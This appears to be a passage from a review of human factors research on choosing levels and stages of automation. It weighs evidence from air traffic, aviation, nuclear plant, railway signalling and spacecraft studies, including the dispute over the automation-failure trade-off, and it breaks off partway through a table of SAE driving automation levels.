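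The argument for automating information more freely than decisions is that a person can still catch a wrong display before it leads to a wrong action. This is plausible when the person can see the raw data, but less so when the system filters them. Inagaki describes how an airliner delays the fire bell if an engine catches fire during take-off. The sensors detect the fire, but the bell stays silent until the aircraft reaches, say, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilots must decide whether to abandon the take-off. The delay is reasonable, because an alarm at that moment could lead the pilots to do something dangerous. But the designers have in effect decided beforehand that the pilots should carry on, although nominally they have automated only the acquisition of information. Experiments on unreliable aids can test whether errors in information really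 do less harm than errors in advice.

### A manual last step

The recommendation on action rests on error trapping, which means catching a wrong decision while someone is carrying it out. Suppose the conflict tool recommends that the wrong aircraft descend. A controller who has to read the instruction to the pilot over the radio must say the callsign and the altitude, and may notice the error, whereas one who only has to press "accept" can do so without reading the instruction.

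Parasuraman and colleagues cite studies of the flight management computer, which stores an aircraft's route and guides the aircraft along it, as evidence for keeping a manual step. The studies compared pilots who entered a change by hand with pilots who accepted it by pressing a single button. The National Research Council panel applied the same thinking to data link, which sends instructions to the cockpit as text. It recommended that instructions affecting control of the aircraft load into the flight management computer only when the pilot actively chooses to load them. This is a weaker safeguard than typing the values in, because a single button press could count as an active choice.

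Manual entry may not work reliably as a check. A tired pilot could presumably copy an altitude as mindlessly as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs. The step also catches only errors that the person can recognise, and a pilot who doesn't know about the mountain ahead won't recognise that an altitude is too low. Typing also takes time and creates new chances for error, so a designer has to weigh the errors it catches against those it adds.

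In some cases the manual step is the problem. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. According to Inagaki, the pilots responded immediately to a ground proximity warning but did not retract the speed brake, which slows the aircraft and which they had extended earlier to descend. He argues that automatically retracting the brake when the pilots applied maximum thrust could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine anyone wanting maximum thrust and the speed brake together.

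This is consistent with the case for error trapping. A manual step can help when the decision might be wrong, but it is no use when the decision is clearly right and the main danger is that someone will forget part of it. At Cali the pilots were right to climb but failed to carry out one part of the manoeuvre. Inagaki's proposal would automate a single action, under a condition that leaves little doubt about what the pilots want, so it is much easier to defend than a high level of action automation for the whole manoeuvre.

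### Weighing one human cost against another

Parasuraman and colleagues provide criteria but no method for weighing them against each other. Suppose that moving the conflict tool from level 4 to level 6 cuts the controllers' workload by a fifth, but they then correctly answer 10% fewer questions about the traffic. The procedure requires the designer to consider both effects but doesn't establish which matters more. Skill loss is even harder to include in the comparison because it may take years to appear, while a simulator shows changes in workload within an hour. The procedure also doesn't specify how bad an effect has to be before the designer lowers the level. Two competent teams could therefore follow every step with the same data and choose different levels.

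In 2000 Parasuraman also published a review, *Designing automation for human use*, which describes the model as an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. That seems too strong, because although the evidence on each criterion can be objective, the choice also depends on how the designer weights the criteria. The review points towards a remedy by surveying quantitative models of people working with automation and calling for researchers to combine them with the qualitative approach.

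The General Automation Level Allocation framework from Ruscio and colleagues makes the procedure easier to follow. A designer first identifies which stages a task involves, then uses a decision tree to choose a level or range of levels for each. Some of the level definitions also specify what the operator must do. At level 2 for action, the operator must be ready to intervene immediately at any time, while at level 3 they must intervene within a reasonable time when the system prompts them. Level 3 for decisions requires enough time for a veto, and the designer should specify what happens after one. Spelling out these requirements makes it harder to overlook the new supervisory work that more automation can create.

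Ruscio and colleagues also explain that a designer might choose the more automated version of their arrival manager because controllers risk mental overload as traffic becomes more complex. But the framework has no weights for deciding when relief from overload justifies making controllers less involved. Validation was still under way in 2024, with plans to collect data to improve predictions of performance.

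Other researchers have worked on the measurements that any weighting would need. *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014) models the division of work between people and automation, and its companion paper discusses metrics derived from such models, from realistic simulations with people or from real operations. In *Designing Human-Centered Automation*, Goodrich and Boer (2000) treat collision avoidance in vehicles as a problem with several attributes, one of which reflects human goals and capabilities. This at least makes the trade-off explicit. Better measurements would help with the conflict tool too, but a designer who knew exactly how level 6 affects workload and awareness would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

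One way around the problem is to measure a burden on people by the errors it causes, since errors already have assigned costs. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) does this for workload, using a batch of cases that each need a yes-or-no judgment. The automation decides which cases to refer to a person, whose rates of correct detections and false alarms depend on how many cases they receive. For each possible number of referrals, the method scores each case by how much it would benefit from human judgment and selects the highest-scoring cases. It then picks the number of referrals with the lowest expected cost. The paper proves that this policy is optimal within its framework.

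Workload counts here only through the mistakes it causes, so nobody has to decide how bad it is in itself. This works well for a single batch of cases with known costs. Designers could in principle treat situation awareness and skill the same way, but they would need to know how quickly error rates rise as awareness falls or as years pass without practice. Those are the numbers they are least likely to have before the system goes into service, especially for skill loss.

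## What experiments show about automating different stages

The recommendation to automate information more freely than decisions is based on the assumption that wrong information does less harm than wrong advice. Researchers have tested this by giving people aids that sometimes fail.

### Information aids and decision aids

Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared two kinds of aid in a simulated air defence task, in which participants had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. One aid identified the aircraft, and the other recommended what to do about it. Neither aid was perfectly reliable, and wrong recommendations harmed participants' performance more than wrong identifications did.

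Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made a similar comparison with pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, and the loss was greater with the command display. Ice on the tail calls for nearly the opposite response to ice on the wings, so a pilot who believes a wrong status display can easily choose the wrong response.

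Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) also varied how often the aid was right. Their participants chose which friendly units should engage which enemy targets on a simulated battlefield. One aid only organised the relevant information, while three decision aids recommended choices in varying detail. The aids were right 60% of the time in one condition and 80% in another. In the 80% condition, participants' accuracy fell further when a decision aid was wrong than when the information aid was wrong. People probably check an aid less when it is usually right, which would make its occasional errors more damaging.

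In a study by Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014), 36 participants moved a simulated robotic arm to a series of targets, as a specialist on a spacecraft might. One kind of automation recommended camera views and another helped control the arm's path, and the experimenters varied the stage that each supported. Later stages of automation progressively improved performance and lowered workload as long as everything worked. In scenarios where the path control or a separate hazard-avoidance system failed, the later stages had severe drawbacks. Li and colleagues concluded that a medium stage was preferable.

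Keeping a person in charge of the last step can also help when the automation works properly. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. Manual control differed significantly from both automated arrangements, with more tracking error.

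These experiments involve two kinds of failure. An aid can keep running but give wrong information or advice, as in the icing study, and the operator then has to notice the error. It can also stop working, so that the operator has to do the job by hand. The operator may notice this at once but lack the awareness of the situation or the practice needed to take over. An operator might cope well with one kind of failure and badly with the other, and much of the later dispute depends on which kind an experiment tested.

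### Combining 18 experiments

The routine-failure trade-off is the claim that more automation helps while it works and hurts more when it fails. Researchers also call it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe testing the claim in a 2014 meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier experiments. The meta-analysis relied on a single ranking, degree of automation (DOA).

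The analysts found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment, with manual control at 0, using three rules:

- a higher level within a stage counts as more automation;
- a later stage counts as more automation;
- a higher level combined with more automated stages counts as more automation.

The rule about later stages can rank some automation profiles that the partial order cannot. For example, it puts the profile (1, 1, 6, 1) above (1, 6, 1, 1) because the first automates decisions and the second automates analysis. But it cannot rank a system with a high level at an early stage against one with a low level at a later stage, a limitation the analysts accepted. None of the 18 experiments compared such systems, so this did not affect the analysis.

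The analysts also ranked the results. If performance differed significantly between two conditions, the better one got the higher rank, and otherwise the two tied. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, for each outcome in each experiment. Take every possible pair of conditions. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the condition with more automation has the higher result, *D* the number in which it has the lower result, *T* the number in which the results tie, and *P* the total number of pairs. If no two conditions have the same degree of automation, then

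τ = (C − D) / √(P × (P − T)).

Three degrees of automation form three pairs. If performance rises significantly at every step, tau is 3/√(3 × 3), or 1. If performance is significantly better at the highest degree than at the other two, which tie, tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. If performance falls significantly at every step, tau is −1. When every pair ties, the formula divides zero by zero, and the meta-analysis lists tau as 0.

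The analysts averaged these values across experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Individual experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 12 positive, 3 zero, 1 negative |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 negative, 4 zero or positive |
| Performance on a second task while it worked | 8 | +0.29 | 3 positive, 5 zero |
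| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 6 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |

The benefit in routine operation is clear, but the evidence for the other effects is weaker than the analysts suggest when they claim to have turned conventional wisdom into "statistical wisdom". They used one-tailed tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and every result in the table except workload fell below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. A two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, doubles the p-values, leaving only the routine benefit below the threshold. One-tailed tests are defensible when theory predicts a direction, but two experiments found higher situation awareness with more automation and two found higher workload, so an effect in the other direction is a real possibility.

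The situation awareness result also combines different kinds of measurement. Some experimenters asked operators directly about the state of the system. Others recorded errors, such as following wrong advice, which the analysts treated as indirect signs of poor awareness. This is reasonable, but it means that poor awareness, which is supposed to explain poor responses to failure, is partly measured by those same responses.

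### The boundary between analysis and decision

The meta-analysis's most useful claim for designers concerns a boundary between information analysis and action selection. In six experiments, some conditions supported only the assessment of a situation, while others also supported the choice of an action. Across these experiments, the analysts report an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. They suggest that people stay aware of the situation when they choose the action themselves, much as they remember words better when they generate them than when they read them.

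Only two of the six experiments measured how well people performed by hand after the automation broke down. Their taus were −0.82 and −1, and the figure of −0.90 is based only on them. The same two analysts took part in both experiments. The four that did not contribute to the figure include those by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues.

Experiments on wrong recommendations, which involve a different kind of failure, give the boundary some independent support. But −0.90 is not a precise estimate of what happens when a designer automates decisions.

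Returning to a single ranking made the meta-analysis possible. An experiment on robotic arms and one on air traffic control differ in their tasks, measures and automated functions, so there would otherwise be no obvious way to combine them. The ranking also put the trade-off in a form that later experiments could contradict.

A system's degree of automation does not identify what the machine does. If performance after a breakdown falls as the degree rises, the cause might be a higher level of automation within a stage, automation of a later stage, or a larger number of automated stages. The last two are especially hard to separate because systems that automate a late stage usually automate the earlier ones too. A designer therefore can't use the ranking to choose between automating analysis fully and automating decisions slightly.

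Tau also does not measure the size of an effect. Suppose that a higher degree of automation saves 5 units of loss per hour while it works and adds 2,000 units each time it fails. It is worthwhile if it fails less than once every 400 hours. Neither of these amounts can be calculated from a tau of +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for failures.

For the same reason, the meta-analysis cannot settle whether medium automation is best. The analysts argue against that rule because each step up seems to add some risk, so no degree brings benefits without it. But they acknowledge that ranks cannot show whether the risk rises steadily or suddenly, and a designer might still find a medium degree where the benefits are large and the added risk is small.

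### Students and professionals

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning count only four experiments with other participants, one of which used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. They report the taus for these four experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Performance by hand after a breakdown | Situation awareness |
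| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calhoun and colleagues (2009) | Military personnel | −0.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | Military personnel | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | Airline pilots | +1 | Not measured | Not measured |

Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the table gives little support for predictions of how people will perform in complex work. They suggest that the trade-off may hold for laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours. They object that the meta-analysis included no warning to designers about applying it beyond such tasks.

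There is a gap in the evidence, but the zeros are only weak evidence of no effect. Each zero means that the experimenters found no statistically significant difference, which is common in small experiments. Calhoun and colleagues had only six participants. Cummings and Mitchell had three for each level of automation, and performance was worse at their highest level with p = 0.07, which counts as a zero under this method.

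The table also leaves out what is probably the best evidence on professionals. Sarter and Schroeder found that pilots did worse with inaccurate command displays than with inaccurate status displays, as the trade-off predicts. The table has no column for this result because the pilots had to deal with bad advice and never had to take over after a complete breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that very few experiments used professionals, but one of those few supports the idea that automating decisions carries a particular risk.

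### Nuclear operators and automated procedures

Jamieson and Skraaning wanted a more demanding test. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report an experiment in which licensed operating crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole nuclear power plant. They had not planned the experiment as a test of the trade-off. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe a reanalysis of data from 2002, apparently from the same experiment.

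Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system, roughly an electronic checklist that can carry out some of its own steps. Each crew worked with four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual execution.

Each scenario began with a roughly half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief system. The crew had to open and close 16 small pilot valves and check that the relief valves closed properly. One relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue to its next step. The best response was to close a separate block valve. Later, a disturbance elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown each brought the relief system back into use. Each time, the stuck valve could cause trouble unless the crew closed the block valve quickly.

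Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and this trend accounted for about 30% of the variation in the scores. If the trade-off had held, crews with more automation would have had less situation awareness and a lighter workload, and would have handled the fault worse. The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload, response times or performance on the fault. However, with more automation, operators reported more difficulty working with the system and staying in the loop.

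The slides also describe an earlier experiment at a simulator run by the French electricity company EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on workload, situation awareness or the response to failures. This result fits only the favourable half of the trade-off. The slides are inconsistent about the participants, describing them first as mostly engineers and elsewhere as licensed operators, and the reported statistics imply that there were only about six of them. Only a very large effect on the response to failures would show up in so small a group.

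### The plant failed but the aid did not

Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the nuclear experiment. The most important is that the trade-off concerns operators who rely on an aid that then stops working or makes mistakes, whereas in the simulator a valve in the plant broke and the procedure system worked as designed. A better aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that does not show how the crew would cope if the aid itself gave them wrong guidance.

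The experimenters reply that this definition of failure is too narrow. Automation depends on sensors, valves and other equipment, and when one of these breaks, the operator can lose the automation's help even if its software is sound. The stuck valve stopped the automated procedure, so the crews lost some support when they needed it. One critic who rejected most of the experiment's conclusions accepted this point, reasoning that many real automation failures are of this kind.

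The stuck valve was a realistic test of whether highly automated procedures leave crews unable to handle plant faults, and there was no sign that they did. But the procedure stopped instead of continuing with the wrong steps, so the crews never had to detect bad advice from the system. The earlier experiments found that decision aids did the most harm when their advice was wrong.

A related objection is that the experiment didn't measure routine performance. An experiment that measures only one half of the trade-off cannot show that the whole pattern is absent. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table gives the experiment a 0 for routine performance, but Wickens and colleagues quote the published paper as stating that it included no such measure. The later replies don't resolve this. Still, the trade-off also predicts worse performance during failures, and an experiment can test that prediction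 without measuring routine performance.

The disagreement over situation awareness is about how it was measured. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant measurements on a six-point scale, and the experimenters checked whether each rating agreed with experts' judgment. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A rating after the scenario might also reflect what the crew eventually worked out rather than what they knew when the fault occurred.

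The experimenters reply that no measure of situation awareness has been validated well enough for process control. They used a simpler substitute for an earlier measure based on eye movements, which had correlated moderately with a standard questionnaire in two studies. They also point out that the meta-analysis accepted many indirect measures. This is a fair complaint about double standards, but it does not show that the ratings captured moment-to-moment awareness. The result is better evidence that operators with more automation still understood what mattered in the scenario than that the automation made them more aware of the plant's current state.

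Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to detect a difference in performance. The experimenters answered this more convincingly, by adding comparable data from two more scenarios. This raised the statistical power to 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. There was still no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The additional data make a large effect unlikely for this kind of fault, but they do not cover failures of the aid.

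The remaining objection is that the experimenters gave too little weight to the operators' ratings, which matched the trade-off fairly well. The experimenters respond that the operators might have disliked the automation because it was unfamiliar, and that the trade-off is a prediction about performance, not opinions. But experienced operators may recognise a problem that didn't affect performance in a short scenario. Their ratings are a reason to test the system under heavier demands, even if they don't show that performance would suffer.

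Critics later suggested that the crews might have expected trouble after the first stuck valve, so that the later scenarios no longer surprised them. They also suggested that a checklist with a clear display, and with few competing tasks, might protect people from losing track. The experimenters say that the crews did face several problems at once, and that many failed to discover or reapply the block valve solution even after repeated exposure. They had also randomised the order of the conditions, which prevents a systematic advantage for any one degree of automation, but a fourth valve failure would still be less surprising than the first.

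### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute over the stuck valve led to a wider exchange in 2024. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions of failure have been either too narrow or too broad for testing models of human performance. The narrow definitions cover little beyond the sudden, unexplained loss of an automatic function, while the broad ones count any unexpected behaviour by the automation.

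They proposed three categories of automation failure. An elementary failure is a fault in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power. A systemic failure comes from the connections between the automation and other equipment, as when a faulty sensor makes it act on false data. In an interaction breakdown, the automation may work as designed, but a hidden mode or misleading display prevents the operator from understanding it.

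The journal published 15 commentaries. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface shows what the automation is doing. Aviation accidents can happen when the automation works exactly as designed but the crew has an incomplete understanding of it. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose four classes of failure based on how people and automation interact, to complement categories based on visible symptoms. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses the limits of the concept of automation failure as the system is defined to include more people and organisations, and defends using several definitions.

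These definitions affect what the trade-off predicts. If any bad outcome with a highly automated system counts as a failure of automation, it is hard to imagine evidence against the claim that automation hurts when it fails. Counting only a sudden loss of function makes the claim easy to test but leaves out many of the accidents that made people worry about automation.

Experiments also test a narrow range of failures. In another of the commentaries, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of driving automation and found only two that tested systemic failures. Many of the studies examined similar situations in which the driver had to take over. Many laboratory experiments present several failures in one session, although an operator of a very reliable system may only ever see one. People are usually worst at detecting the first failure and improve afterwards.

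### Railway signallers

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, studied six signallers, each with at least five years' experience at a large London signal box. The study used three arrangements common on British railways. With manual control, signallers set every train's route themselves. Auto-routes send trains along paths that the signaller has set up in advance, so the signaller steps in only when a train needs a different path. Automatic Route Setting uses the timetable to choose routes and decides which train goes first when two conflict.

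Manual control, auto-routes and Automatic Route Setting all have the same high level of automation for information acquisition. Auto-routes automate slightly more analysis and carry out more actions than manual control, but the level of automation for decisions is the same. Automatic Route Setting has much higher levels for both analysis and decisions, and also carries out most actions. Comparing auto-routes with Automatic Route Setting therefore crosses the boundary identified in the meta-analysis, although the two differ at several stages.

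Each signaller worked for half an hour with each arrangement, and after 15 minutes the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

| Measure | Manual | Auto-routes | Automatic Route Setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
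| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Performance over the whole session (%) | 75 | 82 | 85 |

More automation reduced workload in both halves of the session. The closure raised workload most for signallers using Automatic Route Setting, probably because they had been watching and suddenly had to plan routes themselves. They also spent much more time placing electronic reminders on signals to stop the system from sending trains the wrong way. Even so, their workload stayed below that of signallers using the other arrangements.

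Both forms of automation improved performance significantly over manual control but did not differ significantly from each other, and two signallers did better with auto-routes. Balfe and colleagues suggest that auto-routes, the middle arrangement, can provide much of the benefit with less cost and complexity. Because auto-routes leave the decisions to the signaller, this also suggests that automating execution alone can improve performance considerably.

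The experiment supports the routine half of the trade-off for professionals using automation they work with every day. It provides less evidence about failure. Automatic Route Setting can make poor decisions during disruption, but the simulator gave only one performance score for the whole session, so a gain before the closure could have hidden a loss after it. The experimenters also announced the closure when it happened, which gave the signallers a clear cue to watch the system more closely. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness because they had no validated way to do so for signalling.

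Other studies of nuclear procedures had mixed results. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures, and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness. The trade-off predicts this pattern for routine operation, but the nuclear crews showed the opposite effect on awareness. Hall and colleagues (2023) found some performance benefits from computer-based procedures that displayed plant indicators but did not include the controls. That would fit the advice to automate information before action, though the results only partly supported the researchers' predictions.

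### Novices and experts

Laboratory experiments with novices provide quite strong evidence that automation helps when it works normally. They also support more caution about decision aids than about information aids when either may be wrong. Novices seem to take over less well after a more automated aid fails, as expected, but this evidence comes from nine experiments with mixed results, and the dramatic figure for moving to decision automation comes from two experiments.

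Experts seem to benefit from automation in routine work, as the signallers did, but how they respond to its failures probably depends on the kind of failure. Wrong commands harmed trained pilots' performance more than wrong status information did. But nuclear crews with highly automated procedures handled a broken valve about as well as crews with manual ones. These results are compatible because the pilots had to resist bad advice, while the crews had to deal with a fault in the plant.

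Designers therefore cannot assume that expert operators will catch a decision aid's mistakes, but the meta-analysis does not justify denying experts an automated procedure that has worked well in realistic trials. A better test of the remaining disagreement would give enough licensed crews a procedure system that works for a long time and then, once and without warning, recommends a wrong step. Some crews would receive only information and others would receive recommendations, and the test would measure their performance before and after the error.

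## Separate levels for each system function or task

An airline pilot works with several automated functions at once and can switch most of them on or off separately. A function is a job that the whole system has to do, such as steering. During an approach, the pilot might steer by hand while a computer controls the engines, or control the engines by hand while the autopilot steers. Giving each function its own level of automation would distinguish these arrangements.

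### Four systems on the flight deck

ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline pilot training, wanted airlines to use clearer terms for these systems. Its *Recommendation 16-10* (2016) distinguishes guidance from control. Guidance systems calculate the path the aircraft should follow and show it to the crew. They may also send it to the control systems, which move the aircraft's control surfaces or change its thrust.

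| System | Type | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight management system | Guidance | Stores the route and calculates the path along it, both sideways and vertically |
| Flight director | Guidance | Shows the pilot how far to pitch and bank the aircraft to follow the chosen path |
| Autopilot | Control | Moves the control surfaces to follow the path |
| Autothrottle | Control | Adjusts engine thrust |

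A pilot can fly by hand, following the flight director, while the autothrottle manages the speed. If air traffic control assigns a new heading, the pilot can dial it in with the autopilot still on, and the aircraft temporarily flies that heading instead of the stored route. In cruise, all four systems are usually on.

### Why airlines gave up rigid levels

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) brought together regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers to advise the FAA. It reviewed accidents, incidents, observations of normal flights and industry interviews.

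Airlines' policies on automation varied widely, even among airlines flying the same type of aircraft. Some let pilots use whatever level they considered appropriate, while others required the highest level possible in the circumstances.

Several airlines had started with rigid levels in a simple hierarchy. After using them in training and normal operations, the airlines concluded that automation features do not fit a linear order, because pilots can and do select them independently. They rewrote their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination of features.

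If each of the four systems is either on or off, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Suppose an airline defines level 1 as everything off, then adds the flight director, the autothrottle, the autopilot and the flight management system, in that order. This scale has five levels and leaves out 11 combinations, including the ordinary case in which the pilot flies the stored route by hand, following the flight director, with the autothrottle on. Adding the systems in a different order would leave out a different set of 11. With six systems, there would be 64 combinations but only seven levels.

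Like automation profiles, the combinations of features have only a partial order, because in 55 of the 120 possible pairs each combination includes a feature that the other lacks.

These counts simplify a real flight deck. Some aircraft don't allow every combination, and some combinations are pointless, such as calculating a path that neither the pilot nor the autopilot follows. But most of the systems have several modes, so treating them as on or off understates the variety.

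The ladder also affects what pilots do when they are confused. Some airlines recommended turning off all the automation until the crew had worked out what was happening. The working group thought this might be too simplistic, because in some aircraft it can be better to disconnect the autopilot but leave the autothrottle on. A rule such as "go down one level" has a similar problem, because it sets which system to turn off regardless of what is wrong.

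The finding about rigid levels comes mainly from interviews. It is good evidence that airlines found the levels hard to use, but it does not show that dropping them made flying safer.

### Current FAA guidance

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a non-binding advisory circular for airlines and training centres, takes the same position in nearly the same words. It says levels may be useful for communication but advises airlines to give pilots strategies for choosing combinations. It makes an exception for the highest level, with everything on, and the lowest, with everything off. The exception makes mathematical sense, because only those two of the 16 combinations can be ranked against all the others. The FAA still listed the circular as active in January 2026.

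The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) applies the idea to aircraft design. It states that designers automate specific tasks rather than the aircraft itself, so a term like "autonomous aircraft" is too broad to determine what the FAA should require. The framework puts the automation of each task into one of four categories.

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
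| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

Each step down the table changes exactly one answer, so the categories are ordered, but only within a single task. The category affects both how reliable the system must be and what the pilot has to know. Designers can rely on a supervising pilot to notice the automation's mistakes, but autonomous automation has to handle every possible condition because nobody can step in.

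### NASA's method for spacecraft

The FAA's categories describe a level once a designer has chosen it. Earlier, in 2003, the NASA engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski described a procedure for choosing one in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*. The procedure was for the Orbital Space Plane, a planned vehicle that would carry astronauts but also had to fly without them in some emergencies. They had found no standard method in the literature, much of which seemed to assume that every system should aim for complete autonomy.

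Their procedure has five steps.

1. List the functions that the flight management software has to perform.
2. Assign each function to one of four categories: observe, orient, decide or act. These come from the military strategist John Boyd and roughly match the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues.
3. Have designers, programmers and operators answer a questionnaire about the function.
4. Convert the answers into two limits, one based on trust and the other on costs and benefits.
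5. Take the lower limit and find the matching level on the scale for that category.

Each category has its own scale from 1, where the person does everything, to 8, where the computer does everything and the person sees nothing or can't intervene.

The questionnaire for decision functions has 35 questions, most with a five-point answer. Those on trust ask, for example, how likely an unforeseen situation is, whether a person could understand the function well enough to know when to override it, and whether the same inputs always produce the same output. The others cover topics such as the amount of code, the time available, the operator's workload and how boring the task would be. Proud and colleagues made a high answer favour more automation on some questions and less on others, so that it would be harder for people to steer the result towards the level they wanted.

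For example, a pad abort (abandoning a launch while the vehicle is still on the pad) appears in the list as four functions, one in each category.

| Function | Trust limit | Cost-benefit limit | Nearest level on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor conditions (observe) | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4: the computer shows all the data and highlights what is relevant |
| Evaluate them (orient) | 5.74 | 6.25 | 6: the computer interprets the data and shows all its results |
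| Decide whether to abort (decide) | 5.84 | 6.50 | 6: the computer ranks the options and shows a shortened list with reasons |
| Carry out the abort (act) | 6.76 | 6.63 | 7: the computer acts, informs the person only if the context requires it, and allows an override afterwards |

The questionnaire's notes describe the decision to abort as highly repetitive, because the software has to check again on every cycle, and repetitive work is a reason to automate. The cost-benefit limit for this decision is 6.50 and the trust limit is 5.84, so trust determines the level. The team could accept a level of about 6 or try to raise trust through testing and training. Raising the trust limit above 6.50 would not raise the level further, because the cost-benefit limit would then be the constraint. For carrying out the abort, the cost-benefit limit is already the lower of the two, by a small margin.

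The monitoring function has by far the biggest gap between its limits. This probably has little to do with pad aborts, since 29 of the 30 observe functions in the full list have a trust limit of exactly 4.00. The likely cause is a question about whether a person must be able to override the function, because a "yes" limits the level. Level 4 is the highest on the observe scale at which the computer still shows the person all the data. If this reading is right, the method builds in a rule that a person who may have to intervene should see all the data.

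Proud and colleagues had not yet calibrated the scores, so a 6 from the questionnaire did not necessarily correspond to level 6 on the scale. They recommended using the results mainly to see which functions tended towards more automation than others. The team found what it expected, such as more automation during ascent, when time is short, than in orbit, but this was a weak test because the team also answered the questions.

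Even relative comparisons need care. Proud and colleagues report that decision functions tended to be the least automated in every phase of flight. But the lower limits in their results average about 4.9 for decision functions before launch and 5.7 during ascent, compared with 4.0 for observe functions in both phases. They may not have been comparing the raw numbers, since they warn that a 5 on one scale does not involve the same costs or training as a 5 on another. If so, one can use the scores to compare two decision functions, but not a decision function with an observe function.

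NASA kept the general approach for its next crewed spacecraft, the Crew Exploration Vehicle, which had to be able to meet and dock with another spacecraft automatically. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* describes a successor tool for this vehicle, called the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool.

### Tasks within tasks

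When a pad abort is split into four functions, it is unclear what level the abort as a whole has. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman redefined a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorisations attached to tasks. They had in mind a supervisor who delegates tasks to automation much as a manager delegates to staff. They argued that the supervisor and the automation need to share a model of how large tasks break down into smaller ones, so that the supervisor can delegate all or part of a task.

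If a level is a pattern across tasks, the level of a parent task can only summarise the levels of its subtasks. Suppose flying an approach consists of three subtasks: steering left and right, controlling the descent and controlling the speed. On one flight, the autopilot does the first two and the pilot sets the thrust. On another, the pilot steers and controls the descent by hand while the autothrottle controls the speed. Both approaches are "partly automated", but if the automation failed, the first pilot would have to take over the steering and descent, and the second would have to take over the speed.

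A single label can still be a useful summary. Miller notes in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* that in many frameworks a level is a label for a range of fairly similar relationships between people and automation. An airline might reasonably label its usual arrangement for cruise and use that label in training, but the label alone isn't enough to work out who is doing a particular subtask.

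A designer can also divide each function into the four stages of information processing and assign a level to each stage. Ten functions would then need 40 levels, which would describe the system quite precisely but would be hard for any pilot to remember.

### Driving as a contrasting case

Car manufacturers and regulators mostly use a single scale, which works better for them than a single scale did for the airlines. Their scale, SAE J3016, comes from the engineering organisation SAE International and assigns a driving feature one of six levels according to what the feature does while it is on. As of September 2025, the FAA's framework referred readers to the April 2021 edition.

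| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over if the feature can't continue | Where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Feature does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Feature does both | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
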